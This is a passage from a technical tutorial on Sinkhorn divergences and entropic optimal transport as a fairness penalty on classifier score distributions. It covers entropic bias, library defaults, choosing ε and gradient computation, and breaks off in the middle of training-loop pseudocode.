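The optimal unregularised plan between two identical groups leaves everyone in place, so its transport cost is zero. OT_ε adds a Kullback–Leibler term. Unless everyone has the same score, this term is positive for the plan that leaves everyone in place, the transport cost is positive for the independent plan, and both are positive for every other plan. OT_ε is therefore above zero even for identical groups, and this excess is called the entropic bias.

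### The cost of comparing a group with itself

For a group of two equally weighted scores a distance Δ apart, compared with itself, the bias has an exact formula. By symmetry all the multipliers can take one common value f, and the log-domain update from the previous section becomes

f = −ε log( ½e^(f/ε) + ½e^((f − Δ)/ε) )

Since OT_ε is the weighted sum of the multipliers, it equals 2f, and solving for 2f gives

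OT_ε(A, A) = ε log( 2 / (1 + e^(−Δ/ε)) )

Group A of the running example has scores 0.2 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.4. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0675, more than a quarter of the true W1 of 0.25 between groups A and B.

The bias is larger when scores lie close together, as they do in real groups. Suppose two identical groups each have many scores spread evenly over [0, 1]. Away from the ends of the range, the entropic plan moves each score by a random amount z with density exp(−|z|/ε)/(2ε). The average move is ε and the Kullback–Leibler term is log(1/(2ε)) − 1, so the total is about ε log(1/(2ε)). Effects at the ends add a little, giving about 0.17 at ε = 0.1 and 0.04 at ε = 0.01, although W1 is zero.

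The excess affects training because it grows with Δ; a constant excess would not change which model minimises the loss. If both copies of group A move from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.5, OT_ε at ε = 0.1 falls from 0.0675 to 0.0566, and it reaches zero once all the scores coincide, while W1 is zero throughout. A model trained with this penalty can thus lower its loss by moving everyone's scores closer together even after the groups match. This incentive strengthens as the scores approach each other. Reducing Δ by 0.01 lowers OT_ε by about 0.0002 when the scores are 0.4 apart and by about 0.0027 when they are 0.1 apart.

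Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, demonstrated the effect on 5,000 points on a line, with the same cost |s − t| as here. They held one distribution fixed and moved the points of the other by gradient descent on OT_ε at ε = 0.1. The moving points settled into a shrunken copy of the target. As ε grows, OT_ε tends to the mean distance between the two groups, so the moving points collapse towards the target's median, which minimises that distance. With squared distances they collapse towards the mean instead. *Sinkhorn divergence gradient flows*, a tutorial for the optimal transport library OTT-JAX, shows this collapse at ε = 1. Only one distribution moves in these demonstrations, but a fairness penalty compares two sets of model outputs, so training can shrink both.

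### The Sinkhorn divergence

The remedy is to subtract what each group costs against itself:

S_ε(A, B) = OT_ε(A, B) − ½ OT_ε(A, A) − ½ OT_ε(B, B)

If A and B are identical, all three terms are equal and S_ε is exactly zero, however widely the scores spread. Squeezing two matched groups together no longer lowers the penalty. (While the groups still differ, squeezing can lower S_ε, but it lowers W1 too, so that is a separate problem from the entropic bias.)

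In the running example at ε = 0.1, the regularised distance from group A to itself is 0.0675. For group B, whose scores are 0.5 apart, the distance to itself is 0.0686. Subtracting half the sum of these from the distance between A and B gives S_ε = 0.3066 − ½(0.0675 + 0.0686) = 0.239.

Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017), in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*, used a correction of this kind to train models that generate images. Their version leaves out the entropy terms, keeping only the transport part T, and is scaled by a factor of two: 2·T(A, B) − T(A, A) − T(B, B). In their experiments it seemed never to go negative, but they had no proof.

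Feydy and colleagues proved that S_ε, with the entropy terms included, is never negative, even though it is computed by subtracting terms from a positive quantity. This matters because a penalty that could go below zero would reward some differences between groups. The theorem requires that the scores lie in a compact set, that the cost be Lipschitz (it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the scores), and that the kernel exp(−C/ε) be positive and universal. A positive kernel gives every weighted combination of points a valid squared length, and weighted sums of a universal kernel's functions can approximate any continuous function.

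The cost |s − t| on scores in [0, 1] meets all three conditions. The interval is compact, the cost changes by no more than the scores do, and exp(−|s − t|/ε) is the Laplacian kernel, which is positive and universal. Feydy and colleagues also state that their result covers both this cost and the squared distance for any distributions with bounded support. It therefore also covers logits, the unbounded numbers that a network produces before converting them to probabilities, because any finite list of them is bounded.

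Under these conditions, for every ε above zero, S_ε is symmetric and non-negative, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it tends to zero exactly when one distribution converges to the other. The proof rests on a property of the multipliers. Extended to every possible score x, the multiplier f(x) is the rate at which OT_ε changes when a group puts more weight on x. Let p_A and p_B be the multipliers from comparing A with itself and B with itself. OT_ε is convex in each group's weights, so it lies above its tangents:

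OT_ε(A, B) ≥ OT_ε(A, A) + Σₓ (b(x) − a(x)) p_A(x)
OT_ε(A, B) ≥ OT_ε(B, B) + Σₓ (a(x) − b(x)) p_B(x)

Averaging the two lines and moving the self terms to the left gives

S_ε(A, B) ≥ ½ Σₓ (a(x) − b(x)) (p_B(x) − p_A(x))

The right-hand side is positive whenever the groups differ, because −½ OT_ε(A, A) is a strictly convex function of A's weights with gradient −p_A. The kernel condition makes this function strictly convex.

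S_ε is convex in each group's distribution. This convexity applies to mixing distributions, not to moving individual scores, let alone changing a network's parameters, so it does not guarantee that training will find the minimum.

The correction adds two more transport problems, but they are easier than the first. Each compares a group with itself, so it needs only one vector of multipliers, which Feydy and colleagues update by averaging its old value with the usual Sinkhorn update. Three such steps are usually enough. However, the larger group's own table can be much bigger than the table between the groups. With 900 people in one group and 100 in the other, the larger group's table has 810,000 cells and the table between the groups has 90,000. Twenty ordinary sweeps of the smaller table, at two passes each, process 3.6 million cells, and three symmetric steps on the larger one process another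 2.4 million.

### From W1 to the average squared gap

The table shows how ε affects each quantity in the running example.

| ε | Transport part | OT_ε | S_ε | OT_ε of A with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.250 | 0.0069 |
| 0.05 | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.0346 |
| 0.1 | 0.274 | 0.307 | 0.239 | 0.0675 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 0.145 | 0.1801 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.127 | 0.1980 |

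As ε falls, S_ε tends to W1 = 0.25. It gets there faster than OT_ε because the self terms cancel most of the entropy cost. As ε grows, every plan tends to the independent one and S_ε tends to a combination of mean distances: 0.35 between the groups, minus half of 0.2 within A and half of 0.25 within B, which is 0.125. This is half the energy distance. (The full energy distance is 0.25 here, and its agreement with W1 is a coincidence.)

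The second limit has a simple meaning for scores. A cut-off τ separates a random score in A from a random score in B with probability F_A(1 − F_B) + F_B(1 − F_A), where both cumulative shares are taken at τ. The mean distance between the groups is the integral of this probability over τ. The mean distance within A is likewise the integral of 2F_A(1 − F_A). Combining the three mean distances leaves

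½ · energy distance = ∫ (F_A(τ) − F_B(τ))² dτ

For scores in [0, 1], W1 is the average threshold gap, and the large-ε limit of S_ε is the average *squared* threshold gap. In the example, the gap is 0.5 at half of all thresholds and 0 at the rest, so W1 is 0.25 and the limit is 0.125.

Squaring makes small gaps almost invisible. Suppose both groups' scores spread evenly over nearly the whole range and every score in B is h = 0.05 higher than its counterpart in A. W1 is 0.05, but the average squared gap is about 0.0025. For intermediate ε, the calculation used above for identical groups extends to this case. The plan now moves scores by z with density proportional to exp((az − |z|)/ε), where the tilt a, between 0 and 1, makes the average move equal to h. Ignoring the ends of the range,

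S_ε ≈ ah + ε log(1 − a²), with a chosen so that h = 2aε/(1 − a²)

At ε = 0.01 this gives about 0.03, and at ε = 0.05 only about 0.01. When h is well below ε, the formula reduces to roughly h²/(4ε). So for densely packed scores, S_ε behaves like W1 for differences much larger than ε and like a squared difference for smaller ones. The four-person example does not show this because its scores are far apart compared with ε = 0.05. The dependence on ε also means that a penalty weight λ tuned at one value of ε does not carry over to another.

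### What the software returns

GeomLoss (which runs on PyTorch), POT (Python Optimal Transport) and OTT-JAX cover most uses, but their functions return different quantities under similar names. In OTT-JAX's *Source code for ott.solvers.linear.sinkhorn*, the solver's `primal_cost` is the transport part, `reg_ot_cost` is OT_ε with the Kullback–Leibler term, and `ent_reg_cost` uses the plain entropy instead. OTT-JAX's *Source code for ott.tools.sinkhorn_divergence* combines three values of `reg_ot_cost` into S_ε as defined above.

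The running example works as a test. A developer can pass the scores 0.2 and 0.6 against 0.4 and 0.9 to any function, with cost |s − t| and ε = 0.1, and compare the output with this list:

| Output | Quantity |
|---|---|
| 0.274 | transport part |
| 0.307 | OT_ε with the Kullback–Leibler term |
| 0.168 | the same objective with plain entropy |
| 0.239 | Sinkhorn divergence S_ε |
| 0.537 | the doubled 2017 loss of Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi |

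The transport part of OT_ε is also biased. For group A against itself, it is 0.0072 at ε = 0.1, much less than the full OT_ε of 0.0675, but it is 0.161 at ε = 1.

The regularisation strength is `reg` in POT and `epsilon` in OTT-JAX, but GeomLoss takes a `blur`, which is a length on the scale of the data, and computes ε = blur^p, where p is the exponent of the cost. The cost is |s − t| with ε = blur when p = 1, and ½(s − t)² with ε = blur² when p = 2. According to waxmorph, a library built on GeomLoss, the GeomLoss defaults are p = 2, blur = 0.05 and the correction switched on. These give ε = 0.0025 and an approximation of half the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is 0.0325 in the running example. A penalty based on W1 requires p = 1.

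POT's wrapper around GeomLoss has different defaults again. In Flamary's *Source code for ot.bregman._geomloss*, the wrapper uses squared distances and no correction by default. For squared distances, it sets blur = √(`reg`/2) to account for the factor of ½ in GeomLoss. For plain distances, it sets blur = √`reg`, which makes ε = √`reg` under GeomLoss's rule for p = 1. With `reg` = 0.1, ε would be 0.32, and the running example would return 0.334 instead of 0.307.

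Two OTT-JAX settings can also cause errors. The version of its divergence function that handles many groups at once defaults to squared distances. The `static_b` option skips the self term of the second group, which saves time when that group is a fixed target. In a fairness penalty, both groups' scores change at every step, so this option would bring back half of the bias.

### Choosing ε

Only the ratio of ε to the spread of the scores matters. With cost |s − t|, multiplying every score and ε by the same constant leaves the best plan unchanged and multiplies all the distances by that constant. With squared distances, ε must be multiplied by the square of the constant to keep the same plan. A developer who switches from probabilities to percentages and leaves ε at 0.1 has in effect lowered it to 0.001, where the algorithm needs far more sweeps. Switching from probabilities to logits also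 lowers ε in effect, because logits usually spread over several units, but this is easier to miss.

By default, OTT-JAX sets ε to 0.05 times the standard deviation of the cost matrix entries. For scores spread evenly over [0, 1] in both groups, that standard deviation is 0.24, so ε is 0.012. The library also uses the same ε for all three terms of S_ε by default. This is essential because the cancellation for identical groups and the theorem of Feydy and colleagues both assume a single ε.

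The usual reasons for a larger ε are faster computation and lower sampling error. Feydy and colleagues report that 10 or 20 iterations are more than enough for ε ≥ 0.05 when points lie in the unit square. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) contrasts plain optimal transport, whose error falls like 1/n^(1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, with Sinkhorn divergences, whose error falls like 1/√n with a constant that depends on ε. This is a strong argument for a larger ε in hundreds of dimensions but a weak one for scores, which have one dimension, so speed is the main reason left.

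The following procedure suits a penalty on scores:

1. Train the model once without the penalty, compute |s − t| for pairs of people from the two groups, and start with ε at 0.05 times the standard deviation of these distances.
2. Decide on the smallest difference h that matters, say 0.02. Take one group's scores, add h to a copy of them, and compute S_ε between the original and the copy. The true W1 is exactly h.
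3. If S_ε comes out far below h, halve ε and repeat. For densely packed scores this usually ends with ε well below h.
4. Compute S_ε again with twice as many sweeps. If it changes by more than a small fraction of h, the solver had not converged, and the sweeps need to increase along with the reduction in ε.

Shifting a copy is a better test than comparing the two real groups before training, because the penalty has to work near the end of training, when the difference is small. The initial distance between the real groups is often large, and a large distance looks accurate at almost any ε. If reaching the required h takes too many sweeps, a developer can use a larger ε and a larger λ, but the penalty for small differences is then roughly proportional to their squares.

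ε can stay fixed during training or follow the spread of the scores in each batch. A fixed value gives the penalty the same meaning at every step. But if the scores bunch together as training proceeds, the same ε becomes large relative to their spread, and S_ε drifts towards the squared gap. A value that follows the spread avoids this but fluctuates with each batch. OTT-JAX's *Source code for ott.geometry.geometry* treats such a value as a constant when it computes gradients, so the model cannot lower the penalty by manipulating ε. For most projects a fixed ε is simpler, with the shifted-copy test repeated on the final scores.

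There are few measurements of how much ε matters in practice. *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, by Oneto, Donini and colleagues, uses S_ε as a fairness penalty, but on a network's hidden layer and with squared distances. The search grid listed in the paper covers the penalty weight, weight decay and hidden layer size, but not ε.

*RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) varies the regularisation for a different purpose, reconstructing a black-box classifier from a small number of its decisions. The method uses Sinkhorn divergences to build a typical distribution of inputs for each class. The experiment lowered GeomLoss's blur from 0.2 to 0.005 on Adult, a dataset for predicting income from US census records, with a query size of 50. The reconstruction agreed with the original classifier on a stable share of decisions. The mean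 margin, the difference between an input's distances to the two class distributions, fell from 82.66 to 81.08, a drop of about 2%.

This is reassuring for their method but is weak evidence about scores. They call the blur "ε", but with p = 2 the actual ε is the blur squared, so the sweep covers a 1,600-fold range of ε, from 0.04 to 0.000025. More importantly, a mean margin above 80 implies distances far larger than any blur in the sweep, so even the largest setting was weak regularisation. For scores between 0 and 1, a blur of 0.2 is a fifth of the range. With p = 1 it would mean ε = 0.2. In the running example, S_ε is then 0.208, about 17% below W1, and the shortfall would be much greater for small differences between dense groups.

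## How gradients reach the network

At each step of gradient descent, the training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each network parameter and moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a penalty on score distributions, the program first computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to each person's score. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through the network's layers to convert these into derivatives with respect to the parameters.

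### Exact W1 has a gradient almost everywhere

W1 has no derivative at some points, but these points are rare, and gradient descent can work without a derivative at every point. This weakens a common argument for the entropy term, that W1 cannot be differentiated. Luise, Rudi and colleagues (2018) write in *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance* that the Wasserstein distance "is not differentiable", which is correct in the strict sense. They are explaining why their theory, which needs smooth functions, does not extend to it.

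For two groups of n people, W1 is the average of |s₍ᵢ₎ − t₍ᵢ₎| over the sorted pairs. Each term is linear as long as no score changes rank or passes its partner, so W1 is piecewise linear in the scores. The derivative for a person in group A is +1/n if the partner in B scores lower and −1/n if the partner scores higher. In the running example, A's 0.2 and 0.6 have the partners 0.4 and 0.9, so the gradient on A's scores is (−0.5, −0.5). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so both scores rise. W1 can lack a derivative where its linear pieces meet, but ReLU networks also lack a derivative at some points, and they train well.

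Jiang and colleagues trained logistic regressions with this gradient, using the rule that the derivative of W1 with respect to the cost matrix is the optimal plan. Sorting gives a plan with at most about n + m non-zero entries, so each gradient is quick to compute. As a test on the Adult census data, they switched off the prediction loss, and 10,000 steps brought the score histograms of four groups, defined by race and sex, onto a common target.

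The gradient jumps at two kinds of tie. The first is a score equal to its partner's, where |s − t| has a kink, and the second is a tie within a group. Suppose A's two people scored 0.60 and 0.61, with B still at 0.4 and 0.9. The sorted plan matches 0.60 with 0.4 and 0.61 with 0.9, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). If the first person's score rises to 0.62, the two people exchange partners and the gradient becomes (−0.5, 0.5), although the distributions have hardly changed. At the tie, both plans are optimal, as is any mixture of them, and each gives a different gradient.

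### The entropic plan and the envelope theorem

The entropic plan is always unique and has no such jumps. Pauwels and Vaiter (2022) prove in *The derivatives of Sinkhorn-Knopp converge* that if the costs, weights and ε are twice continuously differentiable functions of a parameter, the plan is continuously differentiable in that parameter.

For the nearly tied pair, the entropic gradient on the first person is ½ tanh((s₂ − s₁)/(2ε)), while the exact gradient is ½ sign(s₂ − s₁). At ε = 0.1, scores of 0.60 and 0.61 have entropic gradients of 0.025 and −0.025, and both gradients pass smoothly through zero as the first score rises past the second.

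The gradient formula follows from a short argument. Let the cost matrix change from C to C′, and let P and P′ be the two entropic plans. The conditions on a plan involve only the weights, so P remains valid under C′. Its cost there can't be lower than the minimum:

OT_ε(C′) ≤ OT_ε(C) + Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (C′ᵢⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)

Exchanging the roles of the two matrices gives

OT_ε(C′) ≥ OT_ε(C) + Σᵢⱼ P′ᵢⱼ (C′ᵢⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)

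As C′ approaches C, P′ approaches P and the two bounds meet, so the derivative of OT_ε with respect to Cᵢⱼ is Pᵢⱼ. The plan also changes with the costs, but by the envelope theorem this has no first-order effect on the value, because P is already the minimiser. Both inequalities also hold for exact W1, but P′ need not approach P when several plans are optimal.

The derivative of |sᵢ − tⱼ| with respect to sᵢ is sign(sᵢ − tⱼ), which is 1 if sᵢ is higher and −1 if it is lower. By the chain rule,

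∂OT_ε/∂sᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ sign(sᵢ − tⱼ)

For each person j in B, the gradient with respect to sᵢ contains a term that moves sᵢ towards tⱼ during gradient descent. The size of this term equals the mass that the plan moves between i and j. The gradient with respect to tⱼ has the same form with the groups exchanged. To get the gradient for a network parameter θ, backpropagation sums (∂OT_ε/∂sᵢ)·(∂sᵢ/∂θ) over everyone in A and (∂OT_ε/∂tⱼ)·(∂tⱼ/∂θ) over everyone in B.

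If the score is a sigmoid of a logit, the factor ∂sᵢ/∂θ contains sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is 0.24 for a score of 0.6, 0.09 for 0.9 and 0.01 for 0.99. A penalty on probabilities therefore has little effect on scores near 0 or 1, even if they account for much of the difference between the groups.

### Why a large ε starves some scores

At ε = 0.1, the plan moves a mass of 0.0596 from the score 0.6 down to B's 0.4 and a mass of 0.4404 up to B's 0.9, so the gradient on that score is 0.0596 − 0.4404 = −0.381. Both of B's scores are above 0.2, so the gradient on the score 0.2 is minus the person's whole weight, −0.5.

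| Penalty | Gradient on 0.2 | Gradient on 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact W1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| OT_ε, ε = 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.381 |
| S_ε, ε = 0.1 | −0.491 | −0.390 |
| OT_ε, ε = 1 | −0.5 | −0.050 |
| S_ε, ε = 1 | −0.299 | −0.250 |

At ε = 1, the gradient of OT_ε on the score of 0.6 is almost zero. The transport plan is close to independent, so this person is matched about equally with a score below and a score above, and their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. As ε grows without bound, the gradient on sᵢ tends to aᵢ(2F_B(sᵢ) − 1), where F_B is the share of B at or below a score. This limit is zero at B's median, regardless of the other scores in group A. This gradient drew points towards the median in the experiment of Feydy and colleagues.

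The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts ½ OT_ε(A, A), whose gradient is Σₖ Qᵢₖ sign(sᵢ − sₖ), where Q is the entropic plan between A and itself. Subtracting this term removes the pull of A's scores towards each other. At ε = 1, Q moves a mass of 0.201 in each direction between the scores 0.2 and 0.6. The subtraction therefore changes the gradient on the lower score from −0.5 to −0.299 and on the higher score from −0.050 to −0.250, so gradient descent pushes both scores upwards by similar amounts.

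For very large ε, the corrected gradient tends to 2aᵢ(F_B(sᵢ) − F_A(sᵢ)), with a person's own weight counted half in F_A. This limit is proportional to the signed threshold gap at that person's score, whereas the exact W1 gradient depends only on the sign of that gap. The correction therefore restores the exact gradient's direction but not its full strength. In the example, the limit is (−0.25, −0.25), half the exact gradient.

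The gradient weakens most when the groups are nearly equal, so training on S_ε slows down as they approach each other. When the scores in B are densely packed and each lies h above its counterpart in A, the gradient on each score is a fraction a of the exact W1 gradient, where h = 2aε/(1 − a²) as in the previous section. With h = 0.05, the fraction is 82% at ε = 0.01 and 41% at ε = 0.05. With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it is 10%. The exact W1 gradient keeps its full size until the scores meet, so with a fixed step size the scores overshoot and oscillate.

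### The kink that remains

The entropy term smooths the transport plan but leaves the kink in |s − t|. When sᵢ passes tⱼ, the sign in the gradient formula flips and the gradient jumps by 2Pᵢⱼ.

This can create a kink where W1 has none. Suppose A's upper score falls from 0.6 to below 0.4. The exact plan pairs it with 0.9 throughout, so the W1 gradient stays at −0.5. But at 0.4 the entropic plan, for any ε, splits this person's mass evenly between B's two scores. The entropic gradient is therefore 0 just above 0.4 and −0.5 just below.

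In larger groups, each jump in the gradient is small because the plan spreads a person's mass over many others. If B has m people spread evenly over [0, 1] and εm is well above 1, the jump is about 1/(εm) of the person's weight. For 128 people and ε = 0.05 that is 16%, whereas the exact gradient jumps by 200% when a score passes the score it is matched to.

### Three ways to compute the gradient

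The envelope formula assumes an optimal plan, but Sinkhorn iterations stop before reaching one. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) compares three ways to compute a gradient from the unfinished result, for general problems of this form.

- **Fixed plan.** The program runs the iterations without recording them, treats the final plan as a constant, and applies the envelope formula.
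- **Automatic differentiation.** The program records every sweep and backpropagates through all of them, so the gradient includes the effect of the scores on the multipliers.
- **Implicit differentiation.** The program uses only the final multipliers, but it works out how they would respond to a change in the scores by solving a system of linear equations derived from the optimality conditions.

Ablin and colleagues show that the error of the fixed-plan gradient is proportional to the remaining error in the multipliers, while the error of the implicit gradient is proportional to the square of the multiplier error. Automatic differentiation comes close to this quadratic scaling if the derivatives of the iterates also converge. The table shows the results of the three methods for OT_ε in the running example at ε = 0.1, starting from g = 0 and stopping after a column update. Each cell gives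 the gradients on 0.2 and 0.6.

| Sweeps | Fixed plan | Automatic | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300, −0.276 | −0.500, −0.368 | −0.500, −0.440 |
| 3 | −0.450, −0.372 | −0.500, −0.403 | −0.500, −0.389 |
| 6 | −0.490, −0.380 | −0.500, −0.383 | −0.500, −0.381 |
| Limit | −0.500, −0.381 | −0.500, −0.381 | −0.500, −0.381 |

Holding the plan fixed gives the wrong gradient for the lower score because that row of the unfinished plan doesn't yet sum to one half. After three sweeps it sums to 0.450, so the gradient on this person's score is 10% too small. The marginal error used in the stopping rule therefore also measures the error in the gradient's weights.

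Automatic differentiation typically takes two to three times as long as the forward computation alone, so the fixed-plan method can run two to three times as many sweeps in the same time. Ablin and colleagues conclude that the extra sweeps are the better use of time when the iterations converge at a steady rate. In the table, six sweeps with a fixed plan leave a largest error of 0.010, and three sweeps with automatic differentiation leave 0.023. Ablin and colleagues found the same ranking by time in an experiment with averages of distributions. Their rates for automatic differentiation cover gradient descent solvers rather than Sinkhorn's algorithm, but their Sinkhorn tests showed the same pattern. They also found that automatic differentiation is the better choice when convergence is slower than any steady rate, as it is in the early sweeps at small ε.

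The two methods also differ in memory use. Eisenberger, Toker and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* that automatic differentiation stores every sweep, so its memory grows with the number of sweeps times the size of the table. Implicit differentiation stores only a few tables, but solving its linear system takes time of order n³. On one graphics card, implicit differentiation was faster beyond about 40 sweeps for 10 by 10 tables, 50 for 100 by 100 and 90 for 1,000 by 1,000. In a task that involved sorting 1,000 numbers, automatic differentiation exceeded 24 GB of memory beyond 50 sweeps.

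Whether memory matters for a group penalty depends on group size. With 128 people per group, 100 sweeps that each store two tables of 32-bit numbers take about 13 MB. With 5,000 per group, they take about 20 GB, while the fixed plan needs a few tables of 100 MB each.

The implicit method can fail at small ε. In the running example, solving the linear system reduces to dividing by q(1 − q), where q is the share of each person's mass that goes to the sorted partner. This divisor is 0.105 at ε = 0.1 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 0.01, where it is indistinguishable from zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Ablin and colleagues found the implicit gradient unstable in their Sinkhorn experiments and excluded it from one of them.

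By contrast, Eisenberger and colleagues report that implicit gradients were more stable than automatic ones. They drop one redundant unknown from the system, since adding a constant to every fᵢ and subtracting it from every gⱼ leaves the plan unchanged. This makes the system solvable, but it remains nearly singular when the plan is close to a one-to-one matching. Their error bound contains 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest plan entry. In the example at ε = 0.01, that entry is about 10⁻⁹, so the bound is too large to be useful.

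For OT_ε and S_ε, the fixed plan is therefore the sensible default. It needs the least memory, requires no linear solve that could fail, and improves with every extra sweep.

### The transport part has a different gradient

The envelope theorem does not apply to the transport part, because the entropic plan does not minimise it. A change in the scores changes the plan, which changes the transport part to first order. In the example at ε = 0.1, the full gradient on the score 0.6 is −0.591, of which −0.381 comes from the costs and −0.210 from the change in the plan.

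A program that computes a plan P and returns the sum of P times C, as is common, can give two different gradients. If it records the iterations for differentiation, it gives the gradient of the transport part, −0.591 on a converged plan. If it holds P constant, it gives the gradient of OT_ε, −0.381. The program then trains correctly on OT_ε but still returns the transport part, so the value in the training log can rise while OT_ε falls.

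Luise and colleagues argue for the transport part, which they call the sharp Sinkhorn distance, because it approximates the exact distance better. They tested it on averaging distributions, which means finding the distribution with the smallest total distance to several others. With squared distances, the exact average of two single points is one point halfway between them. The sharp version recovers this point at every ε, while the version with the entropy term spreads mass around it. They also trained a model to complete the lower halves of drawings and measured how often a separate classifier misclassified the results. With ten types of drawing, the error was 38.9% with the sharp distance and 44.9% with the entropy term.

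These results carry over only partly to a fairness penalty. Luise and colleagues keep the points fixed and vary their weights, whereas in a fairness penalty the weights are fixed and the scores move. They also compare the transport part with OT_ε, not with the corrected S_ε. In the running example, the transport part's gradient is not consistently closer to the exact gradient than that of S_ε. At ε = 0.1 it overshoots on the score of 0.6 (−0.591 against −0.5) by about as much as S_ε undershoots (−0.390). At ε = 1 its gradient on this score is only −0.099. The transport part also keeps the entropic bias that S_ε removes, and computing its own gradient exactly requires a matrix inversion that adds on the order of nm² operations.

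A developer who still prefers the transport part can backpropagate through the Sinkhorn iterations. This needs justification, because a sequence of functions can converge while their derivatives do not. Earlier theorems required every iteration to shrink the distance between any two starting points. Sinkhorn iterations don't always do this, because two sets of multipliers that differ by a constant keep the same difference. Pauwels and Vaiter observe that such a constant has no effect on the plan, and use this to prove that the derivatives of the computed plan converge to those of the entropic plan at a steady rate.

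The rate they prove for the derivatives is the square root of the rate for the iterates, so in the example at ε = 0.1 the guaranteed factor per sweep is 0.76 instead of 0.58, and the derivatives may need twice as many sweeps. They outline an argument that would remove most of this loss. Their theorem also requires a twice differentiable cost, and |s − t| is twice differentiable only where no score in A equals a score in B.

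### Do sample gradients approach the population's?

The gradient described so far is computed from a sample of scores, but the developer wants the groups to match in the whole population. In *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, Le (2026) studies whether the sample's gradients approach those of the population as the sample grows. Le works with subgradients because transport objectives have kinks. At a smooth point the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient, and at a kink the subgradients are all the averages of the slopes found nearby.

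Le proves that subgradients converge for exact transport when the costs and the model's scores have continuous derivatives in the parameters and their size is limited on average. For a large enough sample, every subgradient of the sample objective is arbitrarily close to a subgradient of the population objective at a nearby parameter value, uniformly over any bounded region of parameters. Any stationary point of the sample objective is therefore close to a stationary point of the population objective. Le applies the theorem to a prediction loss plus a fairness penalty with weight λ, where the penalty is half the average squared difference between the groups' sorted scores. The result also covers groups of unequal size.

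The theorem excludes W1 because |s − t| has a kink, and it excludes ReLU networks for the same reason. Le's counterexamples show that the result can fail in these excluded cases. In one, points are spread evenly round a circle and all rotated by an angle θ. The distribution doesn't change, so its distance from the original is always 0, and so is the derivative. But the optimal plan matches each point with an identical one, where the distance between points has a kink and its slope can be anything from −1 to 1. The envelope formula then allows any value in that range, although only 0 is correct.

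Another counterexample compares two samples from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], after a model shifts one of them upwards by relu(θ). In the population, W1 is relu(θ), which has slopes between 0 and 1 at θ = 0. In a sample, the slope just to the right of 0 is the average of the signs of x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎, the differences between the sorted values. These differences shrink as the sample grows, but each sign is still 1 or −1, and the signs do not average out because one sample often lies above the other over long stretches of the range. Le proves that the distribution of the slope approaches the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] as the sample grows.

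Le then builds a case with a false minimum. Three quarters of the mass is uniform on [0, 1] in both groups, and the model again shifts it by relu(θ) in one of them. The remaining quarter sits at 6 in that group and at 4 in the other, and the model shifts it by θ. Near θ = 0, the population distance is

¾ relu(θ) + ¼ |2 + θ|

The population distance rises with θ everywhere near 0, so gradient descent should lower θ until it reaches −2, where the groups match. In a sample, the slope just to the right of 0 tends to ¼ + ¾U, with U random between −1 and 1. With probability 1/3 this slope is negative, and the sample distance then falls as θ increases from 0 before rising again, which leaves a local minimum slightly above 0. Gradient descent that starts to the right of this minimum stops there, far from the solution at −2. Le found such minima in samples of 10,000, and over 1,000 repetitions the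 slopes ranged from about −0.5 to 1, as the theory predicts.

The failure occurs only when both kinks are present. If the model shifted the uniform part by θ instead of relu(θ), the first term of the population distance would be ¾|θ|. The population distance would then have a local minimum at 0, which the sample distance would correctly reproduce.

Neither the theorem nor the counterexamples cover entropic W1, but entropy should help when ε is large compared with the sampling error. The false minimum arises because the W1 gradient keeps its full strength however small the difference. The S_ε gradient weakens once the difference is well below ε. In Le's example with 10,000 points per group, the means of the two uniform parts typically differ by about 0.005. By the formula for densely packed scores, this contributes a slope of only about 0.035 at ε = 0.05, too little to cancel the ¼ from the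 separate points. With 128 points, the typical difference is about 0.04 and the contribution about 0.27, so a false minimum remains possible. This is only an estimate, but it is a further reason not to make ε as small as possible. Le leaves open whether drawing a new small batch at every step has a similar smoothing effect.

Le's counterexamples rule out a general guarantee for W1 with ReLU models, but they don't show that training such networks usually ends in false minima. In these examples, a single ReLU acts on one parameter that shifts most of the scores at once, and its kink lies exactly where the uniform parts match. In an ordinary network, a hidden unit switches on at different parameter values for different people, so averaging over people blurs the kinks. A developer who wants the guarantee can use a smooth activation function and the squared cost. With W1, a developer can compute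 the gradient of the full loss at the final parameters on a fresh and much larger sample. If that gradient is clearly different from zero, the training sample may have created the minimum.

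## Adding the penalty to a training loop

Once a program can compute the gradient of S_ε with respect to every score, the penalty enters training as one extra term in the loss:

L(θ) = prediction loss + λ · S_ε(scores of group A, scores of group B)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the prediction loss is usually the log loss, the average of −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s) over the batch. The penalty weight λ sets how much extra log loss a cut in the penalty can offset. With λ = 0.5, a cut of 0.01 in the penalty offsets up to 0.005 of extra log loss. Some papers use two numbers instead of λ. Jiang and colleagues minimise α times the loss plus (1 − α)β times the distances, which is equivalent to setting λ = (1 − α)β/α.

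One training step, with the Sinkhorn plans held fixed during backpropagation, looks like this:

```
input: inputs x, outcomes y, groups g; parameters θ; λ, ε, step size η

s    = sigmoid(model(x, θ))
loss = mean(−y·log(s) − (1 − y)·log(1 − s))
sA   = s where g = A;  sB = s where g = B

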